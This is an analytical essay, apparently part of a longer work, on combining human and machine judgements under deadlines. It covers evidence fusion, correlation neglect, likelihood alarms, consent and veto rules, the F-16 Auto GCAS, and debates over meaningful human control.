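The experiments on timing do not fill the gap, because Baker and colleagues do not report missed deadlines and the cooking-game study did not measure trust. An experiment on mutual distrust could use existing models of a machine's trust in people, but researchers have mostly tested these models without a person who might distrust the machine in return.

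Such an experiment is harder because researchers have no agreed measure of team trust. Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues (2023), in *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, point out that the term can mean one person's trust in the whole team or a pattern of trust among its members. Researchers have barely explored how to measure that pattern when some members are machines. A person's behaviour may not reveal their trust, since they may carry out a team's decision for social reasons without trusting the team. Researchers can avoid part of the problem for a machine by setting how much weight it gives to a person's report.

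A decisive experiment could use the invented pipeline. The detector's real accuracy would stay the same. A randomly chosen half of the participants would see its true record, and the other half would see a record that made it look worse. Independently of this, the software would give a participant's report either its proper weight or too little. The researchers would also vary the deadline and whether either side could shut the line alone or the software needed the participant's consent.

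By the earlier arithmetic, when both sides have reported a leak, doubt on one side should be enough to cause stalls under the consent rule, but not under a rule that lets either side shut the line alone. If stalls were equally common in all groups with a short deadline and rare with a long one, lack of time would explain them better than distrust.

The main measure would be the share of leaks for which the line closed in time, alongside the number of needless shutdowns. Participants would also estimate the probability of a leak before and after the alarm, to distinguish people who doubt the detector from those who believe it but want more certainty before acting. A "leave it running" button would distinguish a decision not to act from a lack of response, and a log of every report, request and answer would show how long each step took.

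The experiment would need many leaks. If 10% of leaks ended in a stall in one group and 20% in another, researchers would need about 200 independent cases per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With one leak in every 40 suspicious readings, that means 8,000 readings per group, and answers from the same participant aren't independent. Researchers would probably have to make leaks much more common than in a real pipeline. More of the alarms would then be correct, which could lead participants to trust the detector more than a real operator would.

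## How should human and machine perception be combined?

Engineers can remove one cause of stalls by having the person and the machine share their evidence, not just their verdicts. Suppose both have picked up signs of a leak in the pipeline, but neither has enough evidence alone to justify a shutdown. If they exchange only verdicts, both verdicts will be "leave it running" and the two will appear to agree, even though their combined evidence gives a 0.80 probability of a leak.

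Perception fusion means combining what the person and the machine detect into one estimate before anyone chooses an action. The operator reports what the curves look like, the detector supplies its reading, and a program uses their track records to combine the two. Neither side then has to judge how far to believe the other.

Combining human and machine estimates prevents only the stalls that happen because nobody has added up the evidence. It doesn't fix a dropped radio link, and an operator who wants to be 85% sure will still refuse at 80%. If the software needs the operator's consent, the operator can also distrust the combined estimate.

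### Adding evidence

Multiplying odds by likelihood ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, which makes it easier to see what each report contributes. The log-odds of a leak are the logarithm of the odds. With natural logarithms, the pipeline calculation becomes

−3.66 (before any report) + 2.14 (operator) + 2.89 (detector) = 1.37,

which again gives a probability of 0.80. A report of "no leak" subtracts evidence: 1.79 if it comes from the operator and 2.25 if it comes from the detector. Zero corresponds to a probability of 0.5, so if a needless shutdown is as bad as a missed leak, the line should close whenever the total is positive.

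Each number comes from a measured record of detections and false alarms, so a more reliable source counts for more, regardless of the operator's rank or the detector's price.

The method becomes riskier when a source reports how confident it is, because stated confidence may not match the record. Suppose the detector sounds and the operator is "90% sure" of a leak, but in tests where half the pipes were leaking, the operator was right only 60% of the time when claiming to be that sure. Accepting the claim at face value gives it a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the pooled probability to 0.81. The true ratio is 1.5 and the correct probability is 0.41, so the operator's overconfidence causes a needless shutdown. If an operator says "60% sure" but is right 90% of the time, the program calculates 0.41 when it should calculate 0.81, and the line stays open despite the likely leak.

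A program can correct for this by replacing an operator's stated confidence with the operator's past accuracy at that confidence level, but the correction may fail in new conditions. In the dim-light drone task, Baker and colleagues simulated teams of eight whose AI adviser was wrong. Weighting votes by stated confidence raised the teams' accuracy from 42.6% to only 54.4%, and even operators who reported very high confidence were right only about 58% of the time. A correction based on trials with good advice would have greatly overestimated those operators' accuracy.

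### When two judgements beat the better one

In *Optimally Interacting Minds* (2010), Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues studied how pairs of people combine what they see. Both people saw two brief images and judged which one contained a faint oddity. If their answers differed, they talked and agreed on one. Pairs with similar ability did better than either member alone, even without being told whether their answers were right. When the two differed greatly in ability, the pair did worse than its better member.

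A simple model explains both results. Each person conveys how sure they are, and the pair follows whoever is surer. If the two people's sensitivities are a and b, the pair's sensitivity is

(a + b) / √2.

Two equally sensitive people gain about 41% in sensitivity as a pair. A pair beats its better member only if the weaker one is more than about 41% as sensitive as the stronger. With sensitivities of 1 and 0.3, for example, the pair reaches 0.92, which is worse than the better member alone. A program that knew both sensitivities and weighted the reports by them would reach about 1.04. The weaker observer's evidence was therefore useful, but the pair gave that observer's confidence too much weight.

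Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) tested combinations of people and machines in *Bayesian Modeling of Human–AI Complementarity*. People and image-recognition programs classified the same distorted photographs, and a statistical model then combined their answers and confidence. A person and a machine together could outperform two people or two machines, even if one was less accurate than the other, as long as the gap in accuracy stayed within a limit. The limit was larger when the person's confidence and the machine's were less correlated. Including people's confidence ratings improved the results.

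A simpler method by Felipe Yáñez and his team also weights judgements by confidence. The combined judgement can outperform either the human or the AI alone, even in tasks where the AI is already better, according to the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*.

These results are more encouraging than those of Vaccaro and colleagues' first review, in which teams did much worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person. In nearly all the systems in that review, a person made the final decision, whereas here a formula combined the judgements. Much of the shortfall may therefore come from how people combine evidence rather than from a lack of useful evidence, but the comparison is only suggestive because the tasks also differed.

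### When both look at the same sensor

Log-odds can be added only if the two sources' errors are independent. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. One patient in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%.

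If the AI has only reread the doctor's scan the same way the doctor did, its flag adds no information, and the probability that the patient is ill is still 6.5%. A doctor who takes the agreement as independent confirmation will believe the probability is 83.1% and may start treating a patient who is probably healthy. Psychologists and economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

Partial dependence is harder to notice. In the pipeline example, suppose that in 3% of healthy readings an electrical fault makes both the pressure curves and the detector suggest a leak. Their overall false alarm rates are still 10% and 5%, so neither record looks worse. But they now raise a false alarm together in about 3.1% of healthy readings instead of 0.5%. The likelihood ratio of a joint report falls from 153 to about 24, and the probability of a leak from 0.80 to 0.38. A shutdown is no longer justified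 if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad.

Engineers can find this out only by recording how often the two are wrong together. In 1,000 healthy readings, independent errors would produce about five joint false alarms, and the shared fault would produce about 31. The program can then use the measured rate for each combination of reports instead of adding two separate numbers. But measuring those rates requires somebody to check pipes that nobody shut down, and the usual routine may never produce that information, as in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model.

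### The MIT study of November 2026

MIT announced a study of overlapping information on 30 November 2026. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model a person who has to choose between two answers after seeing an AI's evidence. The person and the AI each hold a set of clues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person adds up the evidence as

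(weight on own evidence × own log-likelihood ratio) + (weight on AI × AI's log-likelihood ratio)

and chooses the answer that the total favours.

A person's awareness and trust determine how they weight their own evidence and the AI's. Awareness, from 0 to 1, is how fully they allow for the overlap between the two. Trust multiplies the AI's evidence, and a value below 1 means the person discounts it. If the person and the AI are equally capable and half of the AI's clues are shared, a perfect reasoner gives each side a weight of two-thirds. A person with no awareness counts their own evidence in full and multiplies the AI's by their trust, whatever the overlap.

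To see how much this matters, suppose an operator would be right 84.1% of the time alone and an AI 76.0%. The model gives the following accuracy for an operator who ignores the overlap:

| Share of the AI's clues that the operator already has | Operator gives the AI full weight | Operator gives the AI a quarter of full weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 86.6% |
| All | 82.9% | 84.0% |

Kong and colleagues argue that the best level of trust in an AI depends on how much its clues overlap with the operator's. Distrust wastes useful evidence when the AI's clues are all new to the operator. But when the operator already has all of them, full trust makes the operator perform worse than with no AI, and distrust removes nearly all of that harm.

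A more capable AI can also reduce the operator's accuracy more. With complete overlap and full trust, the operator's accuracy at first falls as the AI improves, reaching a low of 82.7% when the AI alone would be right about 72% of the time, and then recovers. The losses in this example are small because the two answers start out equally likely. They could be larger in the medical example, where a second flag moves the doctor from well below the treatment threshold to well above it.

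WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a copy of MIT's press release, claims that a team with high overlap and strong correlation neglect will do worse than either member alone. But in the paper's model of shared clues, the team can do worse than its better member, but never worse than both.

Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, an existing dataset on 643 people who used GPT-4o or a weaker AI, Llama 3.1 8B, to help answer multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral problems. *Дуракам тоже выдали ИИ* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian site SecurityLab, gives the overall accuracy as 61.2% before people consulted the AI and 82.4% afterwards. GPT-4o was right 88.4% of the time alone and 85.1% with a person.

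People gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight that a perfect reasoner would. Their estimated trust was 0.285, close to the 0.26 weight that Agarwal and colleagues found for radiologists, though the two models define the measure somewhat differently.

The widely reported gain of 2.6 percentage points comes from a simulation in which Kong and colleagues calculated what would happen if people using GPT-4o calibrated their trust in it better. The same change produced almost no gain with Llama. Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026) presents the gain as a test result, but the experiment did not test this change. Adding 2.6 points to the teams' 85.1% gives 87.7%, so even with better calibration they would do slightly worse than GPT-4o alone.

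The data provide much less evidence about double counting. Antipov reports that the researchers did not find that people ignored the overlap completely, but the paper calls its estimate of awareness weak because there was little overlap to ignore. According to Infobae, people knew fewer physics equations than the more advanced AI but more about human norms and moral dilemmas, so the overlap was low in both areas. The radiologists, who read the same X-rays as their AI, provide better evidence that people count shared information twice.

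An interface could warn people about overlap. Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, gives the example of a radiologist whose wrong diagnosis the AI appears to confirm. The interface could show the AI's uncertainty and prompt the radiologist to look for other sources. Looking for them takes time, which the model leaves out, and a pipeline operator with 20 seconds left may have no other source. Training the AI to detect what people miss would reduce the overlap without adding a step.

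### Asking the person first

A program can combine a person's report with a machine's more safely if the person reports before seeing the machine's. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) shows how much a person's report can change when they see the machine's first. In five experiments, 3,132 people faced difficult questions that they could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong.

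Access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, whether people asked for the advice or it appeared unprompted. People with the AI were right about a third as often as people without it, yet almost twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes made them more careful, but they still declined to answer far less often than people who had no AI. The experiments show that a confident answer given after the advice may be little more than a copy of it, and a program that treated this answer as independent would count the AI's mistake twice. Because the advice was wrong by design, the experiments can't show how much harm such advice does on average.

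When a system combines an operator's reports with a detector's, "I don't know" is a useful report. Suppose the two are checking for a leak. If the operator is equally likely to answer "I don't know" whether or not there is a leak, that answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the estimate based on the detector's evidence. Without an "I don't know" button, the operator has to guess or say nothing.

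The extra time depends on how many answers the person has to give. In the puzzle experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure took longer when they answered before the AI did, but they also had to reconsider after seeing its advice. In perception fusion, the operator can answer once and leave the rest to the program.

An operator who is studying the curves loses little if the detector's result stays hidden for a few seconds. An operator who is busy elsewhere needs an alert, but an ordinary alarm would reveal the detector's result. The control room could instead use a neutral prompt, such as "check line 4", for every suspicious pressure reading. If the operator hasn't answered after a set time, the screen could show the detector's result, so that keeping the reports independent doesn't cause a stall.

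### Alarms that show degrees of likelihood

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, so a reading that barely triggers it looks the same as an overwhelming one. A likelihood display has several levels, such as "possible leak" and "probable leak". Suppose the pipeline detector, which catches 90% of leaks with 5% false alarms, divides its alarms this way:

| Alarm | Share of leaks | Share of healthy readings | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a leak before the operator reports |
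|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible leak | 30% | 4% | 7.5 | 0.16 |
| Probable leak | 60% | 1% | 60 | 0.61 |

The probability of a leak was 0.32 after an ordinary alarm, and a shutdown always needed the operator's evidence. In a two-level system, a "probable leak" alarm justifies a shutdown on its own if the operator has no time to look and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. This applies to two-thirds of the leaks the detector catches. The operator should still look if there is time, because reassuring curves would lower the probability to 0.20.

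Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared likelihood alarms with ordinary ones in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*. Participants handled alerts while doing another task. With likelihood alarms, they trusted the system more, complied with alarms more often and did better at both tasks. When participants could check alerts against the raw data, they handled the alerts better with either system, but checking harmed the other task only with ordinary alarms.

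Bartlett and McCarley, by contrast, found no benefit when their aid showed the strength of its evidence, possibly because their participants had only one task. The display may be more useful for helping busy operators decide which alarms to examine more closely than for helping them weigh evidence correctly.

Reading one extra word takes almost no time, and a display can save time if it prevents unnecessary checks. But it can also cause delay if operators learn to postpone every "possible" alarm, even though a third of the detected leaks in this example produce one. The levels are also only as accurate as the records they are based on. If the detector is overconfident, "probable" alarms will be false too often, and operators may discount them as they did the old ones.

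### The person as a special sensor

Amar Marathe and colleagues proposed a more radical design in *The Privileged Sensing Framework* (2018). It treats the person as a special sensor rather than the source of final commands. When the operator presses "close", the program treats this as evidence of a leak and combines it with the other evidence. The framework "privileges" information by giving it special rights, which can vary with the situation, the goal and the characteristics of the person or machine that supplied it.

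For example, a fresh operator's report of a leak might have its usual likelihood ratio of 8.5, but records might show that the ratio falls to 2 near the end of a night shift. If the detector has also sounded, the pooled probability of a leak is 0.80 with the fresh operator and 0.48 with the tired one. The operator's report could also deserve more weight than usual, perhaps when conditions change in a way that people adapt to better than the software does.

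This approach is appealing for urgent decisions because the program never has to wait for a command. It combines whatever evidence it has, so a missing report from the operator makes the estimate less certain but doesn't stop the calculation. However, engineers have to measure beforehand how each person's reliability changes, and may need to monitor the person during the task.

Marathe and colleagues tested the framework in simulation experiments. These can show that adjusting the weights improves a combined estimate under the simulation's assumptions, but not how an operator would react to learning that the software had discounted their report. If the software wrongly classified a fresh operator as tired, it would create the kind of undeserved doubt that leads to stalls.

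The Army's description of the framework also doesn't make clear how much authority the person keeps. In the account quoted by MilitarySpot, the Army says the framework preserves the human as a "primary, critical and central authority" and lets machines detect and mitigate human decisions that would lead to catastrophe. These aims conflict whenever the machine predicts such an outcome from the person's decision. Treating the person as a sensor determines how to form an estimate, but the designers must still decide who may act on it.

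### An estimate that is ready at any moment

A program can also update a running estimate with each report. In the pipeline, the estimate would rise when the detector sounds and again when the operator reports a leak. If the deadline arrives before the operator's report, there is still an estimate to act on. It will be worse than one that includes the report, but nobody has to start combining evidence at the last second.

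Bhattacharyya, Valeriani and colleagues (2021) describe such a system for groups in *Anytime Collaborative Brain–Computer Interfaces for Enhancing Perceptual Group Decision-Making*. Participants watched video of a dark corridor or a night-time outpost and had to identify the people who appeared. The system weighted members' answers using their behaviour, physiological measurements and brain activity. It could give a group decision as soon as the fastest member had answered, and the decision became more accurate the longer the group waited. In both settings, groups with the system were faster and more accurate than groups whose answers were combined in more traditional ways.

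Brain signals might help because people can register something in an image before they choose an answer, or without feeling sure of it. In the system built by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, brain activity indicated how much weight to give an answer. In their drone task, Baker and colleagues also tried combining operators' decisions using only brain signals recorded before the button press. When the AI was wrong, simulated teams of eight that used only these signals were right 68.3% of the time, compared with 54.4% for teams that used stated confidence. Adding the operators' misplaced confidence to the brain signals lowered accuracy to 63.2%.

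Over all trials, including those in which the AI was right, combining brain signals with stated confidence was the most accurate method, at 93.3%, compared with 91.1% for stated confidence alone. That gain is modest, given that it required fitting eight people with electrodes. Many control rooms have no more than two people available, and for teams of two, brain signals alone were slightly less accurate than the operators' own votes (81.2% versus 84.5%).

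Speed also affected how the brain signals helped. In the later paper on fast and slow advice, combining them with behaviour raised the accuracy of eight-person teams from 74.2% to 81.8% when the fast AI was wrong. With the slow AI, it raised the accuracy of four-person teams from 85.9% to 92.8%. Baker and colleagues found that the program often did best using responses made within 0.8 seconds for the fast AI, and within a limit of 1.2 seconds or more for the slow one.

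Waiting a second for a brain signal is practical when the deadline is a minute away, but less so when the whole decision has to be made in 2.5 seconds. The equipment and the data needed to train the program for each person are probably bigger obstacles. Baker and colleagues' teams were also simulated, so nobody had to act on the combined estimate or decide whether to believe it.

### What no sensor reports

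People often know things that no instrument records. The pipeline operator may have taken a phone call from a crew draining the line, which would explain the fall in pressure. A program that treats the operator as a source with an average likelihood ratio of 8.5 would miss the importance of that call. The objection is that the person should therefore keep the final say, because nobody can quantify in advance everything a person knows.

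One reply is that unusual knowledge makes a person more valuable when human and machine perception are combined. Amin and colleagues argue that people and AI have more to gain from each other where people bring information that is hard to digitise, because their information overlaps less. The program needs a way to receive that information. An operator could press "planned work on this line", and the program would then lower the starting probability of a leak before adding the pressure and gas readings. The phone call would affect the estimate directly, however well the operator usually reads curves.

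Some evidence also suggests that human judgement helps most where the machine is unsure. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best policy was to automate cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing, but their judgement was still valuable.

That policy works badly if the machine is confident because it lacks information that the person has. A detector can report a leak with high confidence because nobody has connected it to the maintenance schedule. Engineers can add a button for planned work once they have thought of it, but they can't anticipate every relevant fact, and some will be known only to the operator on duty. The operator therefore needs to be able to enter a reason in their own words. Somebody then has to judge before the deadline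 how much weight to give that reason, because the program has no record from which to calculate it.

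## Who should decide when they disagree and time is running out?

Suppose the detector shows "probable leak", the operator has typed "a crew is draining this line", and ten seconds remain. No more evidence will arrive in time, so the outcome depends on who has the final say. Designers can decide this in advance in several ways.

Besides a consent rule or a veto rule, people and machines can use a fixed priority or a timed transfer. Under a fixed priority, one side's judgement prevails whenever the two differ, as a TCAS collision-avoidance advisory now prevails over an air traffic controller's instruction. Under a timed transfer, one side decides until a set moment before the deadline, and the other decides after that.

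### The same leaks under each rule

A rough comparison is possible using the error rates from the pipeline example, in which the detector is somewhat more accurate than the operator. The table covers 1,000 suspicious readings, 25 of which come from leaks. Suppose the operator judges only by the pressure curves and fails to answer in time in one case out of five, whether or not there is a leak.

| Rule | When the decision comes | Missed leaks (of 25) | Needless shutdowns | Who answers for the result |
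|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent: the software proposes, the operator must approve | When the operator answers, or never | 9.7 | 4 | The operator for refusals, the designers for silence |
| Veto: the software proposes, the operator may object | By the end of the veto period | 5.2 | 14 | The operator for vetoes, the designers for silence |
| Priority for the software | At once | 2.5 | 49 | The designers and managers |
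| Priority for the operator | When the operator answers, or never | 8.0 | 78 | The operator, and the managers for silence |
| Timed transfer: the operator decides, then the software | By the moment of transfer | 3.5 | 88 | The operator before the transfer, the designers after it |

If the operator always answered in time, the consent rule and the veto rule would give the same results, because under either rule the line would close only when both the detector and the operator indicated a leak. When the operator doesn't answer, the consent rule leads to more missed leaks and the veto rule leads to more needless shutdowns.

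The timed transfer does badly here because the weaker judge goes first and can start a shutdown alone. If the operator caught 95% of leaks and gave only 2% false alarms, the transfer would miss 1.5 leaks and cause about 25 needless shutdowns, fewer of each than if the software had priority. A transfer therefore makes sense if the person is the better judge when there is time to think.

The transfer must also come early enough for the other side to act. If the valve takes 15 seconds to close and the deadline is at second 60, the software has to take over by second 45. A transfer at second 55 would shift the blame to the software without leaving it enough time to close the valve. Whichever rule the designers choose, the decision must then stand for a while, or the losing side can undo it.

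### Choosing what silence does

The best default action depends on how harmful each error would be. If the operator hasn't answered, the software has only the starting odds and the alarm to go on, which together put the odds of a leak at 18 to 39, or about 0.46 to 1. Closing the line is the better default if a missed leak is more than 39/18, or about 2.2, times as harmful as a needless shutdown.

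With these figures, of the first three rules in the table, the consent rule is best when the cost ratio is below 2.2, and the veto rule is best when it is between 2.2 and about 13. Above 13, the line should close even if the operator objects, so the software should have priority.

The default can also vary with the strength of the alarm. With the two-level display, closing the line by default is the better choice after a "probable leak" alarm if a missed leak is at least 0.65 times as bad as a needless shutdown. After a "possible leak" alarm, a missed leak must be at least 5.2 times as bad. If it is three times as bad, the software should close the line after an unanswered "probable" alarm and leave it running after an unanswered "possible" one.

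An operator's silence may itself be evidence of a leak, because a real leak can set off several other alarms and keep the operator busy. If the operator fails to answer 30% of requests when there is a leak but only 15% when there isn't, silence has a likelihood ratio of 2, and after an ordinary alarm the break-even cost ratio falls from 2.2 to about 1.1. But if operators tend to ignore alarms that are obviously false, silence is evidence against a leak. Engineers would need records of unanswered requests to know which applies.

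Stopping is a common default because a stopped machine usually does no new damage. But closing a pipeline might cut off a hospital's heating, a driverless car that stops in an intersection can block an ambulance, as in San Francisco, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. The harm also depends on how many machines stop together. Closing one pipeline for an hour may do little harm, but closing fifty because of the same sensor fault could leave a city without gas.

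A partial action is sometimes better than full action or none. If lowering the pressure slows a leak, the operator has longer to find out what is happening, with less disruption than a full shutdown would cause.

### An automatic pull-up at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in US fighter aircraft combines a timed transfer of control with a pilot's veto. The Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed it to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. In *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, Weber (2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

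Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that warnings weren't enough because they are prone to false alarms, pilots don't always recognise them or make the right manoeuvre, and an unconscious pilot can't respond.

Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started its recovery now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the autopilot takes over the instant the path touches the terrain profile. The recovery varies little. The aircraft rolls upright, then pulls up at about 5 g, or five times normal gravity.

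A simplified dive shows how little time that leaves. At constant speed, an aircraft that pulls out of a dive loses a height of

(v² / g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)],

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, n is the pull in multiples of g, and γ is the dive angle. At 250 metres per second, a 45-degree dive and a 5 g pull, this comes to about 450 metres. If rolling upright takes one second, the aircraft loses another 177 metres first. With a safety margin of 50 metres over flat ground, the recovery has to begin at about 680 metres.

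To give the pilot three seconds to consent, the system would have to ask at roughly 1,210 metres, about 530 metres higher. But an alert pilot on an attack run might still be diving on purpose at that height, so the request would often be a false alarm, and an automatic pull-up would ruin the attack.

Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, so it might protect nobody if it interfered too often. Its designers therefore put doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a report on a NASA version for light aircraft, uses two similar measures: "protection", the ability to detect and prevent a collision, and "nuisance", any inappropriate intervention.

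Lyons and colleagues describe tests in which pilots flew towards terrain, began a recovery when they reached their own comfort threshold, and rated their anxiety. The testers then worked out the "nuisance budget", the time between when a recovery no longer seems premature and the last moment it can still succeed. For the F-16, flight tests in 1997 put this at 1.5 seconds, which is far too short for a question and an answer.

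*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) states the same idea as two conditions. The recovery must use the strongest command the aircraft permits, and its lowest point must just reach the edge of the forbidden zone around the terrain. A gentler recovery would have to start earlier, when the pilot might not want it.

In interviews with Lyons and colleagues, 15 test pilots said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also liked two arrows on the head-up display that move together as a recovery approaches, and a manoeuvre that matched their training. The pilots had seen the system work, and one of the researchers, Mark Skoog, had worked on its tests. The interviews are good evidence of what mattered to these pilots, but don't show how much each feature raised trust. Lyons and colleagues warn that the arrows could tempt pilots to fly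 closer to the ground.

### What the pilot can override

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists the requirements for Auto GCAS. The pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery, start one manually, choose the level of protection and turn the system off. Auto GCAS must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. By default, the software therefore pulls up when it has reliable information and otherwise leaves the pilot in control.

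The pilot can end a recovery but can't freely adjust it. Skoog explains why in a summary of press reports by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR. At first, the test team let pilots override the autopilot at any time. But even a slight input in the wrong direction could push the aircraft through its minimum height, and a 0.3-second override lost hundreds of feet of height. The team therefore stopped pilots from controlling roll (banking) and yaw (turning sideways). Pilots can still pull up harder within limits, and can cancel the recovery with a switch on the control stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force.

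This solves a problem that contributed to the Lion Air crash. The pilot and the software can't keep partly cancelling each other's inputs, and a deliberate action by the pilot settles who is flying. But a conscious pilot who knows a better way out has to give up the automatic recovery completely to use it. A disoriented pilot can also press a button to make the aircraft recover by itself, so the machine can take control at the pilot's request as well as when time runs out.

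### How many pilots has it saved?

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness during a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet. His instructor repeatedly shouted "Two recover" over the radio, but the student couldn't respond. With less than four seconds before impact, the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it into a climb.

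The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months. Shapiro counts four saves by May 2016. Wetsig, in *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, counts 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a later, undated count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

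The highest figure comes from the manufacturer. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* quotes a company executive as saying that the technology "has been credited with saving" at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The figures probably differ because they date from different times, but only the lower ones are official.

A count of saves doesn't include needless pull-ups or crashes the system failed to prevent. A similar gap had once held the programme back. Shapiro reports that Colonel Pete Mapes, a military doctor and pilot, found that an earlier study of accidents had no denominators. He added flying hours, and the case for the system became much clearer.

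In testing, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure. If these were independent and typical of real emergencies, the true failure rate would very probably be below 0.2%. Test flights are more orderly than emergencies, so this estimate is optimistic. Still, the saves include people who could not have responded to any warning, and the Air Force added the system to the F-35 in 2019. According to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, the Navy will install it too.

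### Why a mountain is easier than a target

Auto GCAS can take control at the last moment partly because its task is narrow. The terrain is mapped and doesn't move, and the laws of motion determine how late a pull-up can start and still avoid a crash. The pilot and the designers agree that the aircraft should not hit the ground. A needless pull-up normally lasts a few seconds and may make the pilot miss an attack, but the pilot then has control again.

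Few of these features are present when a person and a machine disagree about what a target is. No map shows whether the people in a vehicle are soldiers or a family, and an enemy may try to deceive the sensors. Nobody can undo a strike on the wrong vehicle. The deadline may also be uncertain, because the vehicle could leave in one minute or in twenty.

Suppose a wrongful strike is 50 times as bad as letting a real target escape. By the same arithmetic as for the pipeline, the system should strike only if the odds that the target is genuine exceed 50 to 1, a probability of about 98%. A classifier's output of "98%" justifies a strike only if about 98% of the targets it rates that way are genuine, in that place and against that enemy. Engineers can use hundreds of test flights to check predictions that a plane will hit a mountain, but they can't test a classifier on every street where a war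 might be fought.

The success of Auto GCAS supports automatic action when the hazard is physical, the prediction is accurate and a mistake does little harm. It gives little support for letting software decide who is an enemy.

### Does a veto leave anyone in control?

Critics of veto rules and automatic defaults object that these can leave people in control in name only. An operator who has four seconds to stop an action may do no more than watch it happen. If the action turns out badly, everyone can still blame the operator for not stopping it.

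Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and she argues that the person in an automated system may similarly become the part that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*).

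The article, a Financial Times column from March 2026, gives reasons to take the objection seriously. Military software can propose targets faster than people can examine them, and people often trust machines even after being warned not to. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30% of participants let a partly automated car drive into an object on the road, even though they could have intervened.

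Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them safely with a button or a similar procedure. It doesn't generally require a person to approve every action, although two people must normally confirm a remote biometric match separately before anybody acts on it. A rule that lets a system act unless a person vetoes the action could therefore comply, provided that people can use the veto in practice.

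The requirement for a safe state fits some systems better than others. A hospital can switch off an alert and return to ordinary monitoring, but a car in the middle of an intersection may have no safe state within reach. The early-warning software used by hospital nurses in Romania will probably count as high-risk, according to a study of those nurses, *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System*. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, and the EU has moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026).

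Defenders of automatic defaults reply that requiring consent doesn't give people control either if nobody can respond in time. The F-16 student, for example, had full authority over his aircraft but could not use it. In the control room that receives 1.8 requests a minute, 82% of answers take longer than a minute. If the deadline is one minute, the default decides most cases, even though the rulebook gives the operator the final say.

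This reply shows that a consent rule, like a veto, can exist in name only, but it doesn't make short veto periods acceptable. Suppose checking a proposal takes 20 seconds on average, the times follow the exponential distribution used for the queue, and the veto period is 10 seconds. About 61% of checks will be unfinished when the action goes ahead. Even if every finished check caught any mistake in the proposal, most mistakes would get through.

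The reply also doesn't settle who should take the blame. It seems fairest to hold people responsible for choices they had time to make. The operator can answer for a considered veto, while those who set the default, the veto period and the staffing answer for what happens when nobody could respond. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* similarly recommends that hospitals not hold nurses solely accountable for the limitations of an AI system.

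There is little evidence on whether institutions assign blame this way. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of AI that carries out tasks with some independence, found no study that evaluated accountability or redress after an AI-related error. A log of when each request arrived and how long the person had to answer would at least give an inquiry some evidence.

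### The argument over weapons

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, where the dispute over human control has been sharpest. The Straits Times names this dispute as one source of the row between the AI company Anthropic and the US government in early 2026.

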